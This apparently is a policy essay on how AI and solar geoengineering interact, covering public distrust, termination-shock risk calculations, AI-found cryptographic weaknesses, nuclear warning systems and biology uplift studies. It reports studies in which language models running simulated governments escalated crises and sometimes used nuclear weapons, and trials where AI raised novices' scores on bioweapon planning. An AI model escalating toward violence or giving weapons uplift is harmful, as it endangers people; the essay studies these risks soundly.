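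The votes are a poor measure of distrust in AI itself. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a data center that raises the price of electricity, and many of the same voters might oppose a factory that used as much power.

Opposition to SRM experiments is harder to explain by local harm. In *Taking it outside*, Low, Baum and Sovacool (2022) screened 44 early experiments in climate intervention and studied 21 in depth, covering SAI, marine cloud brightening and three other methods. The experiments posed only minor physical risks, yet many met strong and lasting opposition. Low and colleagues looked for controversial cases, so their sample shows how protests develop but not how often experiments provoke them.

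Ocean fertilisation has the longest history. In this method, people add iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Scientists ran about a dozen trials between 1993 and 2005 without organised opposition. In 2007, the company Planktos announced that it would fertilise 10,000 square kilometres of ocean near the Galápagos Islands. Scientists and environmental groups protested, and the company cancelled the plan. The campaign left a network of groups that later opposed other kinds of climate intervention.

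Two years later, environmental groups challenged Lohafex, a non-commercial trial by German and Indian research institutes. The German government briefly halted it, then let it continue after favourable independent reviews. Low and colleagues describe a similar effect in 2012, when an indigenous community in Canada fertilised the ocean to revive its salmon. SRM researchers, who were themselves struggling for acceptance, denounced the project as "rogue science". They evidently feared that suspicion could spread from one kind of climate intervention to another.

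In 2024, the Alameda council voted unanimously to stop the sea-salt experiment. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* quotes a speaker at the meeting who accused the researchers of going "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny". David Keith, who had helped plan the SCoPEx balloon experiment, suspects that the Alameda team was secretive because SCoPEx had attracted so much attention. He thinks the SCoPEx team talked to journalists too freely.

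Neither team in Keith's account gave the people nearby a real chance to influence its plan before it was well advanced. One project failed after being secretive. The other, SCoPEx, failed after being open, but it was open mainly in the sense that its leaders talked about it. The Saami Council, which represents the Sami people, objected that nobody had consulted it. Researchers may therefore have a better option than Keith's account seems to leave them. The data-centre votes were popular partly because they gave residents a decision to make.

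### Does distrust carry over from one technology to another?

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether distrust of AI makes people trust SRM less, or vice versa. The only evidence is indirect, and it is mixed.

Campaigners move between causes. Legal Planet found that the main website promoting the state bans, Zero Geoengineering, links to sister sites opposing 5G phone networks, genetically modified food and compulsory vaccination. Hester and Segall report that anti-vaccination groups have coordinated efforts to pass the bans. A campaign against AI could easily join such a network. These links show that organisers take their methods and contacts from one cause to the next, but not that their supporters' opinions carry over too.

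A survey showing that the same people distrust both technologies would not prove that distrust of one causes distrust of the other. Anger at experts and officials, which grew during the Covid pandemic, could lower trust in AI and SRM separately. If so, a scandal over AI would not reduce trust in SRM, and more trustworthy AI would not increase it. But if distrust does spread from AI to SRM, SRM researchers have good reason to care about how AI companies behave.

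People can also distinguish between technologies when they have something at stake. Cloud seeding resembles SRM much more than AI does, and many of the bills to ban SRM would ban cloud seeding too. But farmers in the dry western states want the rain, and legislators in several of those states have narrowed their bills so that cloud seeding can continue. If people can oppose SRM while paying for cloud seeding, they can probably oppose a data centre without forming any opinion about SRM.

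The closest experiment concerns AI and politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany about taking part in public discussions of policy. They told some respondents that AI would carry out tasks such as moderating the discussion, and others that people would. Those told about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among people who saw AI as risky.

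Distrust of AI therefore carried over to a political process that used it. An SRM programme that openly relied on AI might lose trust in the same way, although the finding provides little evidence about one that did not use AI. Researchers could cheaply test whether AI control lowers support for SRM by describing the same programme to two random groups and mentioning AI control to only one. They could test the reverse effect by telling one group about a failed SRM programme run by AI, then asking both groups how much they trust AI in hospitals or courts.

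### Can AI help people deliberate?

The German result is awkward because AI may be quite good at helping people reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to mediate in small groups. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several statements the group might share, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the model revised it.

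More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Many participants moved closer to a shared view. The most successful statements kept the majority's position but also included points from people who disagreed, which partly addresses the fear that AI would erase minority views. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

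A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were study participants, not professionals. The main benefit may be scale, since a model can mediate thousands of small groups at once. That would suit SRM, which affects everyone but has few public forums. Researchers have run small public discussions of geoengineering since 2010, and speakers at the same event as Thompson proposed a permanent platform for them. AI could translate between groups in different countries and show each group where the others disagreed.

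However, the participants in these experiments were not making real decisions, and people may be more willing to accept a compromise in an experiment than one that could ruin their harvest. Machen and Pearce would also object to making consensus the goal, because they think a democracy needs open conflict between real alternatives. A mediator could meet that objection by writing two or three competing statements, each in its strongest form, and letting people vote on them.

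AI can also change the minds of some people who believe in conspiracies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot worked by answering each person's evidence in detail, which few scientists have the time or patience to do.

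These people had agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone who believes in chemtrails might refuse to discuss them with a chatbot from a large technology company. Chatbots could also persuade people to believe something false. The company behind a chatbot may also have its own interests. Musk, whose company runs Grok, has proposed cooling the Earth with satellites, so Grok may not be an impartial source of advice on whether to allow them.

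The German survey suggests that organisers should be careful about how they introduce AI. They could let participants choose between a human and an AI mediator, or use AI only to translate and take notes while a person chairs the meeting. Either option would give up some of the savings, but an AI mediator can't help people who refuse to attend, even if it is better than a human one.

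## Can a failure in one set off a failure in the other?

Public distrust might end an SRM programme slowly, through elections and lawsuits, but a war, a pandemic or a cyberattack could stop one overnight. Most research on cascades, in which a failure in SRM triggers another danger or the reverse, concerns a sudden stop. In this scenario, a disaster halts SAI, nobody restarts it, and the warming it was offsetting returns while people are still recovering. AI could help to cause the disaster or help to restart the programme. Nobody has seen any of this happen, so the evidence comes from climate models, economic models and argument.

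### How the main cascade would unfold

Stopping the programme can cause termination shock only if it was hiding enough warming. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) puts the threshold at a few tenths of a degree. About half of the hidden warming would return within a decade, so ending 0.4°C of cooling would add roughly 0.2°C in ten years, on top of any warming from new emissions. An operator who only offset new warming of 0.2°C per decade would take 20 years to reach the threshold, taken here as 0.4°C. If the programme began in 2035, an abrupt stop before about 2055 would not cause termination shock.

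Next, something has to stop the injections for many months. The layer of particles would take more than eight months to halve, and the oceans would slow the warming further. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* describes a study in which a one-year gap in a large programme reduced its cooling by 20%, and the cooling recovered quickly once injections resumed.

If nobody resumes the injections, temperatures rise towards the level they would have reached without SAI. The speed depends on how much warming SAI was offsetting. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker et al., 2014) cites simulations with high emissions in which the Earth warms by 1°C per decade or more. People and ecosystems may struggle to adapt to even a few tenths of a degree per decade. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) cites simulations of about 2°C per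 decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper was written.

By Parker and Irvine's rule of thumb, warming of 2°C in the decade after SAI stops implies that SAI had been offsetting about 4°C, which would require an enormous programme. Modellers have mostly simulated such extreme cases because permanently stopping a large programme gives the clearest signal. Their figures are therefore a guide to the worst case, and stopping a smaller programme would cause slower warming.

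### Two catastrophes at once

Baum and colleagues ask how the returning warming would affect people who had already suffered the first disaster. They assume governments would badly want to keep a large programme going, so it would probably end only if a collapse left them unable to continue it. In their example, a pandemic kills a large part of humanity and ends trade between regions. The survivors farm by hand, as people did for most of history, and might manage if nothing else went wrong.

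Temperatures would then rise by several degrees per decade. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, and the crops suited to a region would change every few years. Because the pandemic would have ended climate forecasting, farmers would not know what to plant, and they might not have the right seed. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, but they call their account exploratory. Survivors could store food in good years, adapt, and eventually rebuild.

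The danger depends on who runs the programme. If one country runs it alone, a local disaster could stop it, but unharmed countries could take over, if only to phase it out slowly. A broad coalition could keep a programme going through anything short of a global catastrophe. Baum and colleagues think that even the Second World War would not have stopped one, because it left the United States with its industry. But a durable programme could also grow for longer and mask more warming, so it would do more harm if it did fail.

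Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would cool the Earth for some years, at first adding to the cooling from SAI. Once the smoke and the SAI particles had both cleared, temperatures would rise above their pre-war level. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, found no study that modelled this cooling and warming together.

Tang and Kemp call termination shock a latent risk, one that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. SAI would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder but some unlikely outcomes much worse. Temperature records would not show the warming that SAI was masking, so a programme could look successful for decades while the danger grew.

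The world might still be safer with SAI, because unchecked warming might also cause a catastrophe. Baum and colleagues propose choosing whichever option has the lower chance of permanently destroying advanced civilisation. They concede that a society spared decades of warming might be stronger when a pandemic or war arrived.

### Would somebody restart it?

Parker and Irvine think that governments could easily avoid a lasting stop to SAI. Hundreds of aircraft would fly from many airfields, so a physical attack could hardly disable them all. If the flights did stop, any capable country with spare aircraft would have months to take over before temperatures rose much. Politicians who opposed SAI could ground their own country's fleet, but to end SAI they would have to force every other capable country to stop too. Most opponents would probably prefer a slow phase-out to a sudden stop, just as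 people who oppose a nuclear power station want it closed safely.

Parker and Irvine also calculate how far the world economy would have to shrink before it could no longer afford the programme, which they assume costs $50 billion in the first year. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before that cost reached 1% of the remaining combined output of the 20 largest economies. The United States or China could lose 70% of its output and still fund the whole programme with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

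Tang and Kemp reply that governments often fail to do things that are cheap and obviously worthwhile. During the Covid pandemic, another three billion doses of vaccine would have cost at most about $120 billion and brought benefits of $17.4 trillion, but production remained too low. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the failed flood defences of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Money also may not be the main constraint. If only about ten states could build a fleet, as Horton and colleagues estimate, few places could supply spare aircraft, engines and crews.

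Some shocks could also disable the backups, such as a spare fleet in another country. Tang and Kemp give the example of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world for months or years. They cite estimates from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of a large storm within about a decade.

Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could end SAI for good, and Tang and Kemp accept that it would take a calamity of that size to stop a large programme for several years. The two pairs disagree about how likely such a calamity is and how well governments would prepare. Parker and Irvine add that a calamity would disrupt farming and medicine as well as SAI. But people already depend on those, while governments can still choose whether to depend on SAI.

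### How the danger grows with time

Suppose each year there is a 0.1% chance of a shock that disables the programme. The chance of a century without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the chance of at least one is 9.5%. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, that rises to about 39%.

A disabling shock causes termination shock only if nobody restarts the programme in time. If restarts fail after one shock in ten, the chance of a lasting stop is 4.9%. This is higher than the 3.9% found by multiplying the 39% chance of at least one disabling shock by 10%, because a programme that restarts can suffer another shock later.

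| Length of programme | At least one shock, at 0.1% a year | At least one shock, at 0.5% a year | Lasting stop, at 0.5% a year, if one restart in ten fails | Lasting stop, at 0.5% a year, if half of restarts fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 years | 2.5% | 11.8% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 200 years | 18.1% | 63.3% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

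Cutting emissions reduces the danger twice over, because the programme can end sooner and hides less warming in the meantime.

A single failure rate for restarts is too simple, since the worst shocks are also the hardest to recover from. Suppose regional shocks have a 0.45% chance each year and global ones 0.05%, and that without backups, restarts fail after half of the regional shocks and 80% of the global ones. The chance of a lasting stop within a century is then 23%. If backups cut the failure rate after regional shocks to 2% but don't change the rate after global ones, the chance falls to 4.8%. Backups are therefore well worth having, but about four fifths of the remaining risk comes from global shocks, even though only one shock in ten is global.

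### What would a lasting stop cost?

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, calculate when SAI would be worth the risk of an abrupt and permanent stop. Their yearly failure rate includes only permanent stops, so a rate of 0.5% is much worse than a 0.5% chance of a shock that might be repaired. In their model, ordinary damage grows with temperature, and catastrophic damage becomes more likely as warming speeds up. They treat 0.015°C a year as a safe rate of warming, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% at eight times that rate.

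If the world does not cut emissions, SAI is worthwhile in this model only when the yearly failure rate is below about 0.5%. The limit rises to 4.5% if somebody can spread the returning warming over 20 years. If strong cuts begin in 2030, SAI is worthwhile in most cases, except where the hidden warming returns in less than five years. The most harmful failure rate is about 3% a year. The highest rate tested, 10%, does less harm because the programme will probably fail early, before it is hiding much warming.

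Estrada and colleagues see a paradox. Governments would turn to SAI because they had failed to cooperate on emissions, but they would need similar cooperation to run it safely. This is a serious worry, though cutting emissions is the harder task because it requires expensive changes in almost every country, while a few countries could keep a fleet flying.

The results also depend heavily on how fast the warming returns. If 1°C returns evenly over five years, the model's formula makes a catastrophe almost certain. Over ten years the chance is about 6.5%, and over 15 years it is less than 0.1%, ignoring any other warming. The assumed losses are also extreme. A full catastrophe costs 25% of world output at 3°C of warming, and the loss grows with the fourth power of temperature, reaching 100% at about 4.2°C. Estrada and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative.

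Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, reach a much more favourable result with a failure rate of 0.5% a year and no restart. In their main calculation, having the option to use SAI makes people better off. The programme begins only at 2°C of warming, and a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before then. If SAI does begin, it prevents decades of damage before it hides much warming.

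They also assume much smaller losses from a stop. If SAI stops when the air holds nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as today, the stop permanently cuts productivity by 12.5%, in addition to the damage from the renewed warming. Without SAI, that much carbon dioxide would cause about 3.5°C of warming in their model. At 3.5°C, Estrada and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 46% of output from a full catastrophe.

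Neither team estimates how likely a stop is. Each assumes a failure rate and works out the consequences. A rate of 0.5% can make SAI look reckless or sensible. Even Hartzmark and Shue find that SAI makes people worse off if a stop is very likely and would do great damage at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

### What AI could add

A cyberattack may be an exception to the claim that SAI would be hard to disable. Parker and Irvine concede that a cyberattack might stop an entire system at once, and Tang and Kemp expect both governments and criminals to target SAI. Any software or AI that ran the programme would give them a way in. In May 2021, criminals shut down a US fuel pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until somebody pays. The attacker could also be someone who knows the system, like the resentful former worker who sabotaged sewage controls in Maroochy, Australia,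 in 2000.

AI could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent. But an attack would cause termination shock only if it kept every capable fleet on the ground for many months.

Accidents can ground aircraft too. In January 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration briefly halted departures nationwide because its system for sending safety notices to pilots had failed. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup.

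An AI model shared by every SAI fleet could be a similar weak point. But the programme would lose only about 2% of its particles in a week without flights, and faulty software can usually be replaced within several months. Flights could stop for longer if nobody remembered how to run the programme without AI, or if operators no longer trusted their measurements. Operators could guard against this by keeping one fleet on different software and regularly practising running the programme without AI.

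AI would probably add more to the danger by making global disasters more likely than by making regional ones more likely. In the example with backups, doubling the chance of a regional shock raises the risk of a lasting stop over the century from 4.8% to 5.6%, while doubling the chance of a global shock raises it to 8.5%. Baum and colleagues warned in 2013 that biotechnology was making new pathogens easier to design, and AI could give that ability to people with little training. Much of the harm might still come from the pandemic or war itself, with termination shock making recovery harder.

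AI could also weaken the political protection that Parker and Irvine rely on, which depends on several countries being able to take over the programme. If AI gave one government a decisive military lead, that government might be able to ground every other country's fleets, and a change of leader there could then end the programme. The government would have good reason to avoid an abrupt stop, since its own people would suffer. But phasing out each degree of cooling would take 50 years if the extra warming were limited to 0.2°C per decade, and few governments keep to a plan for that long.

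### From the climate to AI

A failure could also spread from the climate to AI, though there is little research on this. Baum and colleagues describe how SAI could contribute to a war. Countries in South Asia and Africa that suffer badly from heat might cool the planet, while Russia might object because warmth helps its farming and Arctic shipping. Such a conflict would give governments a stronger reason to rush military AI into use.

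Desperation could have a similar effect without a war. Estrada and colleagues describe a "socio-political tipping point", at which worsening climate damage leads a society to set aside its caution and accept high-stakes remedies. They give SRM and large-scale carbon removal as examples but allow for others, which could include AI. After several failed harvests, a government might put an untested AI system in charge of food supplies, or relax limits on AI development in the hope of better crops and cheap energy.

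Climate disasters can also slow AI down. Heat strains the power grids that data centres depend on, war can interrupt chip supplies, and disaster relief leaves governments with less money for computing. A limited crisis might still speed up AI development, but a global catastrophe would probably halt most of it.

Termination shock would probably come too late to affect the early development of advanced AI. If a programme that began in 2035 could not cause it before about 2055, governments and companies would have almost 30 years from now to make their main decisions about AI. A dispute over SRM could matter much sooner, because it might begin as soon as a country announced a programme.

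### Could AI help with a restart?

AI might be most useful if the original operator had collapsed and another country had to take over without its staff. After a two-year stop, the new operator could not simply resume the old dose, because most of the particles would be gone, some of the warming would have returned, and land would have warmed faster than the oceans. Fast emulators like the one from Farley and colleagues could help compare restart plans. AI could also train new crews from the old programme's records, find faults in stored aircraft and check independent measurements for signs that the layer was thinning.

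AI would help least after the global shocks that cause most of the remaining risk. A solar storm or nuclear war that disabled the aircraft would probably disable power grids and data centres too. A printed manual, or a model stored on protected computers with their own power supply, might survive, but neither could supply missing engines or make a government in the middle of a famine willing to spend fuel on flights to the stratosphere.

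After a regional shock, AI would mostly add to the protection that spare fleets already provide. Even if it made every restart after such a shock succeed, the century's risk in the example would fall only from 4.8% to 3.9%. A smaller programme would reduce the harm from a lasting stop, whatever its cause. Tang and Kemp favour limiting SAI for this reason and combining it with methods that do not share its weaknesses, such as trees, which they note are not vulnerable to solar storms.

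## Do other pairs of technologies interact in the same way?

Nobody has seen AI and SRM affect each other on a large scale, but AI has already begun to change older fields. In cryptography, AI models found flaws this year that human experts had missed. In biology, researchers have tested in a randomised trial whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The evidence on AI and nuclear weapons comes mostly from simulations, but the Cold War is a real case of several dangerous technologies arriving together.

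### AI and cryptography

Cryptography protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. Most websites rely on older methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though nobody has built one yet. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved some "post-quantum" replacements that should resist such a computer and is still testing others.

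One candidate was HAWK, a system for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) reports that HAWK reached the third round of testing on 14 May, after 18 months of evaluation. HAWK remained a candidate for another 11 weeks.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography had a team of AI agents attack HAWK. The agents read the published research and tested ideas by computer. One agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

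HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry would allow an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find until the AI found one. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

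Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports a gap of 17 hours but notes that Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics.

The AI may have brought the discovery forward only slightly. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Daan van Gent, who had worked on a similar attack and thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. People have also broken earlier candidates late in the process without AI's help, including SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

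Even so, AI can find results faster than people can check them. In a week, the same AI model found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. This is a small example of the asymmetric acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about.

### Attacks that strengthen confidence

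On 30 November, Anthropic published further AI results on lattices, including a new quantum attack. Two of NIST's approved post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking them. Using it to break even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer.

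The attack matters because the work it requires grows relatively slowly as the lattice gets larger. If the work of breaking a system grows as 2ⁿ, where n measures the size of the lattice, doubling n from 256 to 512 squares the attacker's work. If the work grows only as n raised to the power log₂ n, the same change takes it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, about 131,000 times more. The new attack has this kind of slower growth, though it also has enormous overhead that the example leaves out. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security in another way, so the slower growth does not apply to them directly. The panel expects people to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems.

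Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for a less efficient kind of lattice with less internal structure. Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. A failed attack is reassuring only if the attacker was capable and tried hard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious flaw. A failed search lowers that chance to about 5% if the search would find such a flaw half the time, and to about 1% if it would find the flaw 90% of the time. The panel therefore wants AI companies to disclose which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

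### Less time to replace old encryption

Two days after the lattice results, the NSA (the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency) and two other US agencies jointly warned that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not said which methods are affected. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

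A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why such discoveries can leave institutions with so little time. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. Secrets are in danger if

x + y > z.

The rule works this way because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already copying such data.

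Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and nobody expects to break the encryption for 20. The hospital has ten years to replace the encryption. If AI brings the break forward to 12 years from now, the hospital has only two. A 40% cut in the time until the break has cut the time to prepare by 80%. If the replacement takes five years, as the hospital had planned, three years' worth of records will be exposed before their ten years are up.

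Official timetables have started to shift in this way. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for the move, which phases out RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). About six weeks later, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several more years moving their own systems but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. AI and progress in quantum computing are both reasons for the hurry.

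Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration could take important systems down, and that secrecy about the affected methods makes it harder to decide what to replace first. The NSA is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and Soghoian cites a report that the agency has already halted some of this research. Limits might keep dangerous findings from leaking, but foreign researchers could still find the same flaws, and defenders would then learn of them later.

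All these effects run from AI to cryptography, and they can raise or lower the risk. None of them required an AI system to fail. If attackers exploited a broken cryptographic method to steal an AI model, cryptography would also affect AI, but that is still conjecture.

### Warheads, missiles and computers

Between 1952 and 1960, three technologies changed how a nuclear war might start. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957. In 1960, the first American radar station built to detect such missiles began operating in Greenland.

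Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and computers each made another of the three more useful or more necessary. Early long-range missiles could miss by miles, which mattered much less if they carried a hydrogen bomb. Missiles could cross between the superpowers in about 30 minutes, while bombers needed many hours. Officers therefore needed computers to interpret radar signals in time for them to respond to an attack.

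Together, nuclear missiles and computerized warning systems created a danger that neither created alone: a government might launch missiles within minutes because a computer had wrongly shown an attack. Warning systems could make mistakes about bombers too, but commanders had hours to check, and they could call back their own bombers, which is impossible with missiles.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a large Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and its screens showed an attack under way. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. NORAD later built a separate site for such tests.

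The officers avoided disaster partly because they had information from outside the faulty system. Missile submarines, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960, offered more general protection, because a government confident that its submarines would survive an attack had less need to launch before it was sure it was under attack.

Diplomacy took longer. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They did not agree to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects until 1971, 11 years after the Greenland radar began operating. They adapted, but for much of that time they relied on nothing going badly wrong.

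### AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence rests on the belief that a country could still retaliate after being attacked. Submarines and mobile launchers support that belief because they are hard to find. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could add to this vulnerability by searching satellite images for launchers or picking out a submarine's faint traces in noisy data.

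Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an enemy has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy destroys all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. Even at 90% each, at least one submarine survives almost two thirds of the time. But suppose the enemy has a new AI method that is equally likely to find every submarine or none. The average number found is five, the same as with independent 50% chances, but the chance of losing all ten is now 50%. A shared weakness is therefore much more dangerous than a gradual improvement in tracking. It would be similarly dangerous for several SAI fleets that relied on one AI model.

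Geist (2023), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, argues that AI could improve hiding as well as searching, by helping the hider with decoys and false signals. Neither side can be sure in advance who will benefit more, and a government that could find enemy submarines would have good reason to keep that secret. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported on workshops with nuclear and AI experts, who thought that mistaken beliefs about AI's abilities could do as much damage as the abilities themselves. A country might build more weapons, or prepare to launch them sooner, because it wrongly feared losing them. Fear of SRM as a precise weapon could likewise do damage even if it were mistaken.

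AI could also help leaders interpret a warning. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and the warning system produces a false alarm once every ten years. Then only about 1% of alarms are real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer without missing any real attack, the share rises to about 9%, so most alarms are still false.

The improvement would reduce the danger unless people came to trust the system far too much. If officers wrongly believe one false alarm in 100, the old system leads to a mistaken belief about once in 1,000 years. With ten times fewer false alarms, the new system would be worse only if officers became more than ten times as likely to believe one. That might happen if nobody on duty had ever seen the system make a mistake. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with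 help from an algorithm or a person. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew most did so less.

### War games with AI

Several research teams have asked language models to run simulated governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in crises where eight imaginary countries could negotiate, arm or attack. All five escalated at times, often in ways hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

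Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three newer models as opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used smaller "tactical" nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often provoked the other side than made it back down, and no model ever chose to give in.

These results depend heavily on the game. A player who has nothing real to lose and is offered nuclear options may well try one, as human players sometimes do. Comparing the models with people is more informative. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly with details of the scenario.

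Machines may also cause escalation without giving advice. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND Corporation, 2020) describes a war game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation the players had not intended.

None of these studies shows that a government would let a model decide on a nuclear strike, and the United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the broader principle reported from Shenzhen two years later, this agreement appeared in both governments' published accounts of the meeting.

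The American promise of 2022 covers the steps that inform the president's decision as well as the decision itself, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. A leader could follow the Lima statement and still have only ten minutes to act on an AI system's account of what was happening, with no time to question it. The 1979 case suggests that a more useful promise would be to keep an independent source of warning data and people who know how to read it.

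AI mainly has a one-way effect on nuclear risk, by changing how safe each side thinks its weapons are. If a faulty AI warning led to a launch, the interaction would also be a cascade.

### AI and biotechnology

Researchers have tested in two ways whether AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. They have asked people and models questions, and they have watched beginners work in a laboratory. The two methods give very different impressions of the risk.

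AI has outscored experts on difficult virology questions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model, released that April, scored about 44%.

AI also helps beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so people did not always make good use of the help.

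Anthropic found a similar result in a 2025 trial of its Claude Opus 4 model. It asked small groups of people to draft plans for a biological weapon, without carrying them out. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model posed a serious risk and released it with stricter safeguards.

The laboratory evidence is much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of safe laboratory tasks related to virus research. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models as well as the internet finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Knowing what to do evidently did not give people the manual skill and judgement that the work required.

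So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The people with AI did somewhat better on most of the tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success slightly less likely.

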